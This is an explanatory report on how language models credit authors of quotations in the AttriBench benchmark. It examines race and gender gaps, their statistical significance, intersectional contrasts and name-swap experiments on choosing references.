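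The effect is even stronger in GPT-OSS-120B. When asked directly, it named under 2% of the authors correctly, so it can hardly be leaving out names it could have supplied. Yet its S_omit is 10.4 points lower for White men than for Black women, and almost all of that gap comes from wrong names. By contrast, about ten points of Claude's 14.5-point gap come from correct credit.

Models seem to produce an author's name more often for lines by White men, whether or not the name is correct. This may be because those lines more often resemble sayings that circulate with a famous name attached, or because the groups differ in genre, which the researchers did not match.

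### Knowledge and discretion

Separating what a model knows from what it volunteers requires looking at the two prompts together, one quotation at a time. A better measure of discretion would keep only the quotations whose author the model names correctly on the direct prompt, and count how often it names nobody on the indirect one:

conditional omission = P(no name on the indirect prompt | true author named on the direct prompt)

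For example, if a model could name who wrote 25 out of 100 lines by Black women but left the name out of its summaries of ten of those 25, its conditional omission would be 40%. The other 75 lines would not count. Neither S_omit nor overall accuracy gives this figure, but dividing accuracy on indirect prompts by accuracy on direct prompts roughly estimates how much correct credit remains when nobody asks for it.

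| Indirect accuracy as a share of direct accuracy | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 45% | 49% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 62% | 53% | 60% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 77% | 74% | 67% | 71% |
| GLM-5 | 84% | 85% | 88% | 86% |

The difference between White men and Black women is less than half the gap in S_omit for every model in the table. For Claude and Kimi-K2.5, the difference between White men and Black men is about as large as the gap in S_omit. If GPT-5.1 had kept 54% of its correct credit for Black women, as it did for White men, it would have named them in 13.3% of its summaries instead of 11.4%, closing about two of the seven points between the groups. The other five points come from authors the model also failed to name when asked directly. With GLM-5, White men have no advantage on this measure, although its S_omit is nearly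 16 points lower for them than for Black women.

The ratios are approximate because they compare group totals, and a model might name different authors on the two prompts. Even a conditional measure would not account for how well a model has learned each name. A model that names an author correctly in one answer out of three has learned the name less well than one that gets it right every time, and may be more likely to omit it from a summary. Comparing only lines that a model credited correctly in all three direct answers would reduce this problem but shrink the sample.

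A model can fail a direct question about an author and still have learned something about them. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) asked three models who wrote each of 9,108 scientific papers from eight fields. They compared each answer with the true author list and calculated the share of names that appeared in only one of the two. For papers with at most two citations, that share exceeded 98% for every model. It fell as citations rose, reaching 36% for GPT-4o and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the most cited papers.

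The researchers then turned the task into a multiple-choice test, in which GPT-4o had to pick the true author list from four of the same length and from the same field. On papers with at most two citations, it scored 79%, where guessing scores zero. Its score fell when the researchers made the wrong lists more plausible by including a real collaborator of the first author, but it stayed far above chance. A model can sometimes rule out an unlikely list without remembering the paper, so 79% may overstate how much GPT-4o remembered. Still, it had evidently learned a lot that it could not produce unaided.

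A multiple-choice version of AttriBench could list the true author alongside three equally famous people of the same race and gender. If models did as well on Black women's lines as on White men's, the gap on direct prompts would come from difficulty recalling names, not from the names' absence in training. If the gap remained, the models would probably have learned less about who wrote the Black women's lines.

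Zhong and colleagues also examined the internal activations of two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Activations just before an answer began accounted for about 60% of the variation in papers' citations, on a logarithmic scale, compared with 13% for the titles alone. Suppressing this signal increased errors on papers that the model otherwise credited correctly. The models apparently represent how well known a paper is before they produce any name. A similar signal might influence whether a model volunteers the author of a quotation, but this experiment did not test omission because it required an answer every time.

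### When the prompt contains the author's name

Supplying the name removes the most obvious kind of ignorance. Evidence-conditioned suppression, or S_evid, is the share of answers to the indirect prompt that fail to name the true author although the prompt contains the name:

S_evid = P(a(q) ∉ M(q) | indirect prompt, a(q) ∈ R(q))

Here a(q) is the true author, R(q) is the retrieved text, ∈ means "is in" and ∉ means "is not in". Unlike S_omit, this measure counts a wrong name as a failure. For instance, a model could name the author of one of the other four quotations in the prompt.

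| S_evid (%) | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | White | Black | Asian | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.3 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 26.4 | 16.0 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 32.0 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 15.1 | 20.7 | 21.1 | 25.6 | 17.6 | 21.8 | 26.3 | 31.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 16.9 | 18.2 | 15.0 | 16.9 | 23.8 | 23.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.9 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 9.2 | 9.8 |
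| GPT-5.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 12.1 | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| GLM-5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

GPT-5.1 named nobody in more than half of its summaries when the prompt contained no evidence of authorship, but when the prompt included the author's name, it credited the true author at least 95% of the time in all four race-and-gender groups. This suggests that most of its omissions came from not knowing or recalling the name, and few from a general reluctance to mention authors. However, the evidence may also have acted as a hint, because a prompt that lists five quotations with their authors makes authorship look more relevant than a bare quotation does.

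GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-4 Maverick failed to credit Black women about 11 percentage points more often than White men. Across the nine models given the full test, this failure rate (S_evid) averaged 8.7% for White men and 12.6% for Black women, and these two models account for about 60% of that gap. Claude and GLM-5 had very low rates for every group. Among racial groups, Claude's rate was highest for White authors, but its reduced sample had about 300 quotations per group, so the differences between groups come from only a handful of quotations.

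GPT-5.1 failed to name Asian authors in 12.1% of answers, compared with 4.2% for White authors and only slightly more for Black authors. With about 300 answers per group, that is roughly 36 failures for Asian authors and 13 for White authors. The paper's figure does not mark this difference as significant because it marks White authors only when their rate is significantly lower than every other group's, and the rate for Black authors was too close. Strong models can therefore still omit some groups' names more often, even when they are given the answer.

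These gaps are better evidence of uneven discretion than S_omit, but they do not isolate race or gender. A model that associates a name with a well-documented life has material for a summary about the author, but it may summarise the theme of the line instead if it has learned little about that name. GPT-OSS-120B could recognise very few quotations, but it may well have learned about the people who wrote them. Attaching different names to the same lines would help show whether the name itself changes the answer.

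### Asking for the author if relevant

Berman and colleagues also tried a prompt between the direct and indirect ones, asking for a brief summary of the context, "mentioning the author if relevant". With the evidence attached, this wording nearly eliminated the problem. GPT-OSS-120B named Black women 99.0% of the time, up from 73.6%, and White men 98.8% of the time, up from 84.7%. Llama-4 Maverick named both groups about 99% of the time. Even for Asian and Latino authors, the models gave the right name in about 97% of answers or more.

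The large gaps in S_evid appeared when a request left open whether to include the author in the answer. Some models then included White men more often, but a mild hint that authors might matter raised inclusion to nearly 100% for every group. A company that builds a search assistant could easily add such a hint to its model's instructions. It is unclear whether this would work as well with real search results, where the author's name may be buried in a long page.

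The hint did much less when the models had no evidence.

| GPT-5.1 without evidence | White men | Black women | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt | 18.3% | 11.4% | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| "Mentioning the author if relevant" | 23.3% | 15.0% | 8.3 | 1.6 |
| Direct prompt | 34.0% | 24.8% | 9.2 | 1.4 |

GPT-5.1 correctly named more authors in both groups as the prompt asked for the author more explicitly. The gap between the groups widened in percentage points, while the ratio stayed about the same at first and then narrowed. Better wording can lead a model to credit an author it would otherwise omit, but only if it has learned the author's name.

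### Who gets the credit instead

When a model gives a wrong name, the writer loses credit and someone else often gains it. Kimi-K2.5 left out the author less often than GPT-5.1 did, but about half of its answers to the indirect prompt contained a wrong name. AttriBench reports whose lines lose credit, but its scores do not record who gains it. Black women as a group would lose more credit if models attributed their lines mainly to famous White men than if models attributed them to better-known Black women.

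Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution*, propose a measure of how unevenly false credit falls on individuals. They studied programs that guess who wrote an anonymous text by comparing its style with samples from known authors. Such programs serve in criminal investigations, where false credit means false suspicion. The programs rank all the candidates, and the Misattribution Unfairness Index, or MAUI, measures how much more often some people land near the top of the ranking than chance would predict:

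MAUIₖ = Σ max(0, cⱼ − Eₖ) ÷ [k × (N_q − Eₖ)]

Here cⱼ is the number of times candidate j appears in the top k places, and N_q is the number of texts in the test. Eₖ is the number of appearances a random ranking would give each candidate, rounded up. The sum counts only candidates who appear more often than expected. A score of 0 means nobody does, and 1 means the same k people fill the top k places every time.

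On a set of Reddit users, the index for the top ten places ranged from 0.09 to 0.31 across five programs. One program put a single user in the top ten 39 times as often as expected. On a set of blogs, the most accurate program placed the true author in the top eight 97% of the time but had the second-worst fairness score. People whose writing was close to the average of all samples were at the greatest risk of misattribution, probably because an average style is a plausible match for many texts.

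The index could be adapted to quotations. AttriBench's race-and-gender set has 7,964 quotations by 2,968 authors, so if a model named one author at random for each quotation, each author would be named about 2.7 times, which rounds up to 3. Suppose instead that the model wrongly credited each of 20 famous authors with 103 quotations, and credited nobody else with more than three. The surplus would be 20 × 100 = 2,000, and the index would be 2,000 ÷ 7,961, or about 0.25.

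That figure would be the same whether all 20 were White men or five came from each group. Alipoormolabashi and colleagues deliberately used no demographic data, so their results do not show which groups carry the risk. They also acknowledge that a random ranking is an imperfect standard, because some candidates resemble the author more than others. Random credit would be an odd standard for quotations, since famous people say more of the lines that others repeat. A chatbot can also name anyone, including someone who does not exist, so the researcher would first have to decide who counts as a candidate.

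Two other studies suggest different answers about which groups might receive the false credit. Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, trained style-based classifiers on Reddit comments by people who had stated their gender, birth year or native language. When the true author was among the candidates, the classifiers made mistakes at similar rates for every group. The researchers then removed the true author, which forced a wrong answer. The classifiers now attributed both women's and men's comments more often to someone of the same gender as the true author. They showed a similar tendency for generation and native language, though it was not significant in every comparison. If language models also guess from style or subject, much of the credit that Black women lose might go to better-known Black women.

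Zhong and colleagues examined language models and found little overall skew in the names the models wrongly credited. Judging by surnames, Chinese names made up 17.3% of the false credits and 16.2% of the true authors. When the researchers counted each distinct wrong name only once, English and other Western names were about one and a half times as common as expected, while Russian and French names were underrepresented. But surnames reveal little about whether an American author is Black or White, and a made-up co-author may not correspond to any real person. A wrong answer about a famous line is more likely to name a real celebrity, who can receive the same false credit repeatedly, as Voltaire has for Hall's sentence.

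## Whether the gaps are statistically sound and whether race and gender compound

AttriBench has 1,991 quotations in each of its four race-and-gender groups. A different sample of authors and quotations would have produced somewhat different rates, so a gap is evidence of a difference between groups only if it is larger than sampling chance would produce. Under cautious assumptions, the gap in S_omit between White men and everyone else is larger than that in all 11 models, but the much smaller gap that puts Black women last is not in any of them.

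### What the asterisks mean

Berman and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for each model's overall accuracy. If they repeated the study many times with fresh samples, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. To compare groups, they use t-tests, which divide the difference between two averages by its standard error, the typical size of the error that sampling introduces. They call a difference significant if p is below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time if the two groups had the same rate.

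In their figures, a model's best-treated group gets an asterisk only if it did significantly better than every other group at that threshold. This rule is strict enough that only about 0.6% of models would get an asterisk by chance if all four groups had the same true rate and the standard errors were right. But it also misses real differences when the top two groups do about equally well. With the author's name in the prompt, Mixtral failed to credit White men in 9.2% of answers, White women in 9.7%, Black men in 12.1% and Black women in 13.4%. The difference between White men and Black women is significant on its own, but Mixtral gets no asterisk because the two White groups are close.

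### One gap worked through

GPT-5.1's S_omit, the share of answers to the indirect prompt that name nobody, was 47.1% for White men and 60.3% for White women. For two rates p₁ and p₂, each based on n quotations, the standard error of the difference is:

SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n] = √[(0.471 × 0.529 + 0.603 × 0.397) ÷ 1,991] ≈ 0.016

The gap of 13.2 percentage points is therefore about 8.4 standard errors from zero. This distance is the z score, and it exceeds 1.96, the usual threshold for significance. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 10 to 16 points.

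The formula assumes one answer per quotation, whereas the published rates average three. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows what averaging does. A score varies partly because some questions are harder than others and partly because the model answers the same question differently each time. Repeating the question K times divides only the second part by K:

variance of the average score = (variance between questions + variance within questions ÷ K) ÷ n

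The standard error above is therefore slightly too large, which makes it conservative. Treating all 5,973 answers per group as independent would make it too small, because three answers to one prompt tend to agree.

Simple calculations of this kind do not reproduce every asterisk in the paper. In the set of four racial groups, GPT-OSS-120B omitted White authors' names 4.0 points less often than Latino authors' names (z = 2.8), but the figure gives White authors no asterisk. With the name in the prompt, DeepSeek's failure rate was 1.9 points lower for White authors than for Black authors (z = 1.6), yet they have an asterisk. The paper does not specify whether its tests compare quotations or individual answers, and neither choice explains both cases. The asterisks are best read as a rough guide, alongside the size of each gap.

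### Several quotations by one author

The 1,991 quotations in each group come from 742 authors, or about 2.7 per author. A model that has never learned an author's name will probably leave it out of its answers about all of that author's lines, so the second and third lines add less information than the first. Statisticians call such a set of related observations a cluster. Miller gives a standard error that allows for clusters:

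SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j≠i (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)]

Here s_ic is the score on quotation i by author c, and s̄ is the average of all scores. Each product is positive when two quotations by the same author both score above average or both score below it. If an author's quotations tend to score on the same side of the average, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the simple one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, but only 10% larger on another reading test.

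The paper's tables do not contain scores for individual quotations, but they allow a cautious bound. If a model treated all of an author's lines identically, and every author had the same number of lines, each group would contain only 742 independent observations. The standard error for GPT-5.1 would then rise to 2.6 points and z would fall to 5.1, with an interval from about 8 to 18 points.

z could be even lower, because authors have between one and ten quotations each and those with more quotations count for more. The most uneven split that the published totals allow would give 138 authors ten quotations each and nearly everyone else one. A group would then be equivalent to about 274 independent quotations, and z would be 3.1, so the gap would still be significant. The true z is probably much nearer the top of this range. For example, it would be about 6.9 if scores on quotations by the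 same author correlated at 0.3.

A better test would also use AttriBench's matched groups of four authors. An analyst could subtract the White man's omissions from the White woman's in each group, then calculate the standard error from the spread of the 742 differences. This would account for clustering, because each group would count once, and it would remove some of the noise that fame adds. The noise reduction would probably be small, since matched authors often differ in fame by a factor of two. If their scores correlated at 0.1, the standard error would shrink by only 5%.

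Another option is to repeatedly draw whole foursomes at random, with replacement, and recalculate the gap each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does something similar, resampling whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent. Berman and colleagues have released their data and code, so either test should be practical.

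### Many comparisons

With enough tests, some results will look significant by chance. Comparing White men with three other groups in 11 models takes 33 tests for S_omit alone. Adding the other set, accuracy on direct and indirect prompts, and the tests with evidence brings the total to 264.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 0.05 level produced at least one false difference in 19% of runs. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, cut this to 4%. In real data on six models, five of 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three did afterwards.

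For 264 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is a z of about 3.7. GPT-5.1's gap between White men and White women passes it on a cautious count of 742 independent observations per group. The table uses the same count in every model to assess how far White men's S_omit is below the nearest group's and how far Black women's is above the next group's.

| Model | White men below nearest group (points) | z | Black women above next group (points) | z |
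|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 12.7 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.4 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.2 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 10.0 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| GLM-5 | 10.0 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 9.7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 9.7 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8.5 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 8.3 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
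| Qwen3.5-397B | 7.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

White men's advantage is significant in all 11 models at the usual threshold, and in nine after correcting for 33 tests, which requires a z of about 3.2. The evidence that Black women rank last is much weaker. If all 1,991 quotations were independent, Black women would differ significantly from the next group in seven models, but with 742 observations the difference is not significant in any model.

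### Why 11 models are not 11 confirmations

Black women come last in all 11 models, which looks like strong evidence even if no single model's result is conclusive. If Black women, White women and Black men had equal true rates and the models were independent, the chance of Black women coming last in every model would be (1/3)¹¹, or about one in 177,000.

But all the models responded to the same quotations. If the sample happened to include unusually obscure lines by Black women, every model would tend to omit those authors. Finding out whether a gap extends to other authors requires adding authors, not just models. The models also learned from much the same text, so they have similar blind spots.

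Research on other tasks suggests that models' errors overlap heavily. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one reason.

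Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned this kind of overlap into a number. He asked nine models from seven families, all of them also represented in AttriBench, whether one sentence follows from another. He then applied a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish for the number of independent opinions that a panel is worth:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

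Here k is the number of models. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine models gave about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. With the same correlation, AttriBench's 11 models would also be equivalent to about 2.2, because extra models add almost no information when errors are this correlated. The chance of Black women coming last in both of two independent models is one in nine.

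Measuring the correlation on AttriBench's own answers would show whether it differs for quotations. It might be lower than for Kohli's task, but it could also be higher. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, averaging 15 models did not reduce their bias on one data set, although independent models would have cut it almost fourfold.

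### Small gaps when the prompt contains the name

The gaps in S_evid, the failure rate when the prompt contains the author's name, are mostly smaller. In the race-and-gender set, White men get an asterisk in only three of the 11 models (Gemini, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-4 Maverick). DeepSeek's rates for White men and Black women differ by less than one standard error, and GLM-5's rate is slightly lower for Black women than for White men.

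GPT-5.1 and Claude also get no asterisks, but for them this is weaker evidence that no gap exists. Their reduced sample of 1,200 quotations came from 300 foursomes, with one quotation per author, so clustering is no longer a problem, but the groups are small. GPT-5.1's rates ranged from 3.6% to 4.6%, and the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 1.6 points. A test of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it was about six points wide. The average gap between White men and Black women in the nine fully tested models was 3.9 points, so the smaller test could easily have missed a gap of that size.

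Among the gaps from the reduced samples, the one between Asian and White authors for GPT-5.1 stands out. The model failed to name Asian authors about eight percentage points more often than White authors (z = 3.6). That difference would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 33 comparisons between White authors and the other racial groups on this measure.

### Errors that a larger sample does not remove

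All these calculations depend on accurate measurements. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, showed that measurements can be badly unreliable when a language model does the scoring. They had three models answer mental health questions from simulated patients, then asked other models to judge the answers, for example on whether they advised seeing a doctor. In the same set of answers, one judge, OLMo, found this advice significantly more often when the patient's message lacked detail, while another, Qwen, found it significantly less often. The judges' average agreement was 0.118, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The contradiction between OLMo and Qwen was about writing style; differences in treatment advice by patients' race and gender were not significant, though the judges varied there too.

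In *CyclicJudge* (2026), the choice of judge accounted for more than 94% of the variance in scores on a conversation benchmark at the default settings. AttriBench is less vulnerable to this problem because a program scores responses by searching for names, with an error rate of about 1%. If those errors all fell in one group and in one direction, they would shift that group's rate by about four points. That shift could not produce a 13-point gap, but it could change the ranking of Black women, White women and Black men in most models.

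The wording of the prompt is probably a bigger concern. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) counts the choice of prompt and judge as part of the uncertainty, and finds that ordinary standard errors are 53–70% too small in its safety and ideology examples. The same proportion would reduce GPT-5.1's z of 8.4 to between 2.5 and 4. This is an illustration, not an estimate for AttriBench, which uses a different scoring method. Still, wording clearly matters in AttriBench, because asking for the author "if relevant" almost eliminated the gaps in S_evid. A study could sample wordings as well, by testing many versions of the indirect prompt.

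### Whether the two gaps add up

The published rates also make it possible to ask whether race and gender compound. If they simply add, the gap between White men and Black women should equal the gap between White men and White women plus the gap between White men and Black men. The interaction contrast measures the departure from this sum:

contrast = (Black women − White men) − (White women − White men) − (Black men − White men)
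= Black women − White women − Black men + White men

For GPT-5.1's S_omit, the contrast is 63.9 − 60.3 − 59.8 + 47.1 = −9.1 points. Berman and colleagues do not report this contrast, which is calculated here from their S_omit table.

| Model | White women's gap | Black men's gap | Sum | Black women's gap | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 13.2 | 12.7 | 25.9 | 16.8 | −9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.2 | 12.9 | 24.1 | 14.5 | −9.6 |
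| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.2 | 10.0 | 21.2 | 13.9 | −7.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.6 | 5.5 | 13.1 | 10.4 | −2.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 10.2 | 9.7 | 19.9 | 14.5 | −5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.4 | 13.5 | 25.9 | 16.8 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 9.7 | 10.9 | 20.6 | 13.9 | −6.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 7.1 | 10.9 | 18.0 | 13.6 | −4.4 |
| GLM-5 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 22.0 | 15.6 | −6.4 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 11.6 | 8.3 | 19.9 | 13.0 | −6.9 |
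| Mixtral-8x7B | 8.5 | 14.9 | 23.4 | 16.0 | −7.4 |

The contrast is negative in all 11 models and averages −6.8 points. Models omit Black women's names most often, but the gap is smaller than the race gap and the gender gap added together.

A contrast of four rates is noisier than a difference between two. For GPT-5.1, the contrast has a standard error of 2.2 points if all quotations are independent, which gives a 95% interval from −13 to −5. With 742 observations per group, the standard error is 3.6 points and the interval runs from −16 to −2. With the most lopsided clustering, the contrast would not differ significantly from zero. Across the models, ten of the 11 contrasts are significant if quotations are independent, and five are significant with 742 observations per group. The interval for the average contrast also depends on how much the models overlap. With 742 observations per group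 and Kohli's correlation, it would run from about −11 to −2. If the models were identical, it would just about reach zero. A contrast below zero is therefore likely but less certain than White men's advantage.

Percentages can create this pattern artificially, because a rate that is already high has less room to rise. Analysts often check for this by converting each rate p to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which have no upper limit. On this scale, GPT-5.1's contrast is −0.36, with a standard error of 0.09 if the quotations are treated as independent, or 0.15 with 742 observations. If the race and gender gaps had added on this scale, GPT-5.1 would have omitted Black women's names in 71.7% of answers rather than 63.9%. The log-odds contrast is negative in every other model too, so the limit at 100% does not explain the result.

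Compared with Black women, GPT-5.1 omitted White women 3.6 points less often and Black men 4.1 points less often, for a total of 7.7 points, but it omitted White men 16.8 points less often. The advantages of being White and being male therefore combine to more than their sum, which is equivalent to the disadvantages of being Black and being a woman combining to less than theirs. This happens because White women, Black men and Black women were omitted at fairly similar rates, and White men much less often.

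Accuracy on direct prompts shows a similar pattern, with each of the other three groups trailing White men by about six points on average. The pattern disappears when the prompt contains the author's name. Across the nine fully tested models, the S_evid contrast averages +0.7 points and stays within two points of zero, so the race and gender gaps roughly add. This suggests that White men's extra advantage comes mainly from what the models recall, correctly or not, about the quotations.

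Remaining differences in fame are unlikely to explain the contrast, because the earlier estimates of those differences are nearly additive. Exposure to the particular lines might contribute a little, since white women's names appear with their quotations less often than any other group's, which would widen their gap and push the contrast below zero. But exposure could account for all of GPT-5.1's contrast only if a tenfold increase in those appearances cut omissions by nearly 90 points.

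### "Worst off" and "more than additive"

GPT-5.1 omitted Black women's names in 63.9% of answers, the highest rate of any group. This ranking does not show that their disadvantage is more than additive. The rate would have to exceed 73%, which is where it would be if the race and gender gaps simply added together.

If Crenshaw's remark that the intersectional experience exceeds the sum of racism and sexism is read as arithmetic, it implies a positive contrast, which S_omit contradicts. But she was describing an experience, and that doesn't imply the same pattern in every measurable rate. Her argument against treating race and sex separately requires only that separate averages can misdescribe what happens to Black women, and any nonzero contrast is enough for that. An audit of GPT-5.1 by gender alone would find women's names missing about nine points more often than men's, which understates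 the gap among White authors (13.2 points) and overstates it among Black authors (4.1 points).

Other studies of language models also give reasons not to assume that combining attributes shifts bias in one direction. *Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models* (2021), which examined gender, disability and religion, concluded that single-category biases are a poor guide to the combined bias. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 479,066 test items by adding attributes without changing the correct answer, for example turning "female employee" into "older female employee". They then counted how many answers became wrong and how many became right. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 items right, and the added attribute makes 45 of those answers wrong but corrects 45 of the wrong ones, the overall score stays the same even though 90 answers have changed. Across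 ten models, Zhang and colleagues found both kinds of change, in proportions that depended on the task and subgroup, and they do not claim a universal direction of harm.

Some answers would change even without the added attribute, because a model can give different answers to the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument* accounts for this by first comparing two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. In a study of bias, repeating each original item would serve the same purpose.

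Many intersectional studies report only the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated subgroups. *Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models using Confidence Disparities* (Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) does this with WinoIdentity, a set of 245,700 prompts covering 50 combinations of gender with another attribute. In one sentence, a physician sees a nurse and calls "her" or "him" to perform CPR, and the model must identify whom the pronoun refers to. The researchers put a word such as "young" or "Black" before the occupation. They measured confidence as the probability of the right occupation minus that of the wrong one, then subtracted the lowest subgroup average from the highest. The largest disparity among five models was 0.40, when the subgroups were rich and poor women and men. For race, disparities ranged from 0.09 to 0.33.

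This measure cannot show whether two disadvantages compound. For GPT-5.1's S_omit, it gives 63.9 − 47.1 = 16.8 points, but it would give the same figure if White women and Black men were both at 55.5%, where the race and gender gaps would add exactly, with no compounding. In WinoIdentity, one model's average confidence that "she" referred to a mechanic was −0.065, and it fell to −0.24 when the mechanic was gay. To tell whether gender and sexuality compound, one would also need to know how much "gay" lowered the model's confidence for "he".

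The gap between the best and worst subgroups also tends to grow with the number of subgroups, because noise pushes some averages up and others down. If four groups had the same true rate and 742 independent observations each, the expected gap between the highest and lowest measured rates would still be nearly four points. A small gap can also reflect poor performance for every group. Pythia had the smallest disparities of the five models on most attributes, largely because it performed badly for everyone. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that six models could show small disparities between subgroups even when their answers were unevenly distributed.

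Finer subgroups make these disparities harder to measure. Khan and colleagues describe a combinatorial explosion in the number of prompts, and a benchmark built from real authors also runs short of people to include. If AttriBench kept the same total number of quotations but split every group in two by a third attribute, such as nationality, the standard error of a gap between two of the new groups would rise by about 40%. A contrast across all three attributes would have twice the standard error of the current contrast between race and gender. For GPT-5.1 on the cautious count, that doubled standard error would be about seven points, which is larger than the average contrast between race and gender.

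## Experiments that change only the author's name

A benchmark of real authors is limited by how many people there are to compare, but researchers can invent as many names as they need. Because a name-swap experiment changes only the name, a difference that persists over enough repetitions must come from the names. AttriBench cannot support the same conclusion, however closely its authors are matched, because the Black women and White men in it wrote different lines.

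A model cannot recall invented authors, so changing only the author's name would miss most of the gap on AttriBench's direct prompts. The model must also see the name and the text together. The main experiments so far therefore use academic tasks, such as picking references and scoring manuscripts. These tasks show how a model treats a work under a given name, which is related to but different from whether it would mention the author.

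### Picking references

He tested whether changing only the authors' names changes which references a model chooses. The experiment used 660 papers, 30 from each of 22 fields, all from April and May 2024, after the models' training data ended. Each paper came with 50 of its own references. Every reference had two sets of invented authors, one all male and one all female, with distinctly male or female English first names, and surnames meant to reinforce the cue.

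GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, all since superseded, read a paper's title and abstract, then 20, 30 or 48 of its references. In the main tests, they chose the ten most relevant. Because the paper had cited every candidate, the models were often choosing between references of similar relevance, so even a weak preference could change which ones they chose.

The names rotated through each pool, so a pool of 20 papers with five under women's names appeared in four versions. Each paper kept the same position in every version and carried women's names in one and men's names in the other three. Any advantage a paper had from its content or position therefore applied to both genders.

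The experiment used two measures. The selection rate ratio, introduced earlier, divides a group's share of the selected papers by its share of the pool. The normalised selection difference, or NSD, compares how often papers are selected under each gender's names:

NSD = (men's rate − women's rate) ÷ (men's rate + women's rate)

Each rate is the number of times the model selected a paper under that gender's names, divided by the number of times papers appeared under those names. The result is 1 if the model selects only papers under men's names, −1 if it selects only papers under women's names, and 0 if it selects both at the same rate.

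Suppose that a model works through ten papers, each with four versions of a 20-paper pool containing five sets of women's names. It sees women's names 200 times and men's names 600 times, and makes 400 selections. If it selects 95 papers under women's names and 305 under men's, the results are:

| | Women's names | Men's names |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pool | 25% | 75% |
| Share of the selections | 23.75% | 76.25% |
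| Selection rate ratio | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| Selections ÷ appearances | 47.5% | 50.8% |

The NSD is (0.508 − 0.475) ÷ (0.508 + 0.475), or about 0.034, so a paper is about 7% more likely to be selected under men's names than under women's.

### Balanced and unbalanced pools

When a pool contained equal numbers of men's and women's names, no model showed a significant preference for either. Differences appeared only in unbalanced pools. The table gives the average NSD over all fields, where positive numbers indicate a preference for men.

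| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male pools | 0.031 | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Mostly female pools | 0.020 | 0.011 | −0.030 | −0.021 |
| Men as a minority against women as a minority | 0.042 | 0.019 | −0.011 | −0.001 |

The two Claude models favoured whichever gender was in the majority. GPT-4o favoured men in both kinds of pool, and more strongly when they were the majority. The last row compares papers under men's names in mostly female pools with the same papers under women's names in mostly male pools, which removes the effect of majority status. GPT-4o's score of 0.042 there means a paper was about 9% more likely to be selected under men's names. GPT-4o-mini's averages also lean towards men, but most of its differences were not significant.

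The preferences were stronger in larger pools. They weakened slightly, though not significantly, when the model could select more papers, and were still noticeable when it chose 30 of 48.

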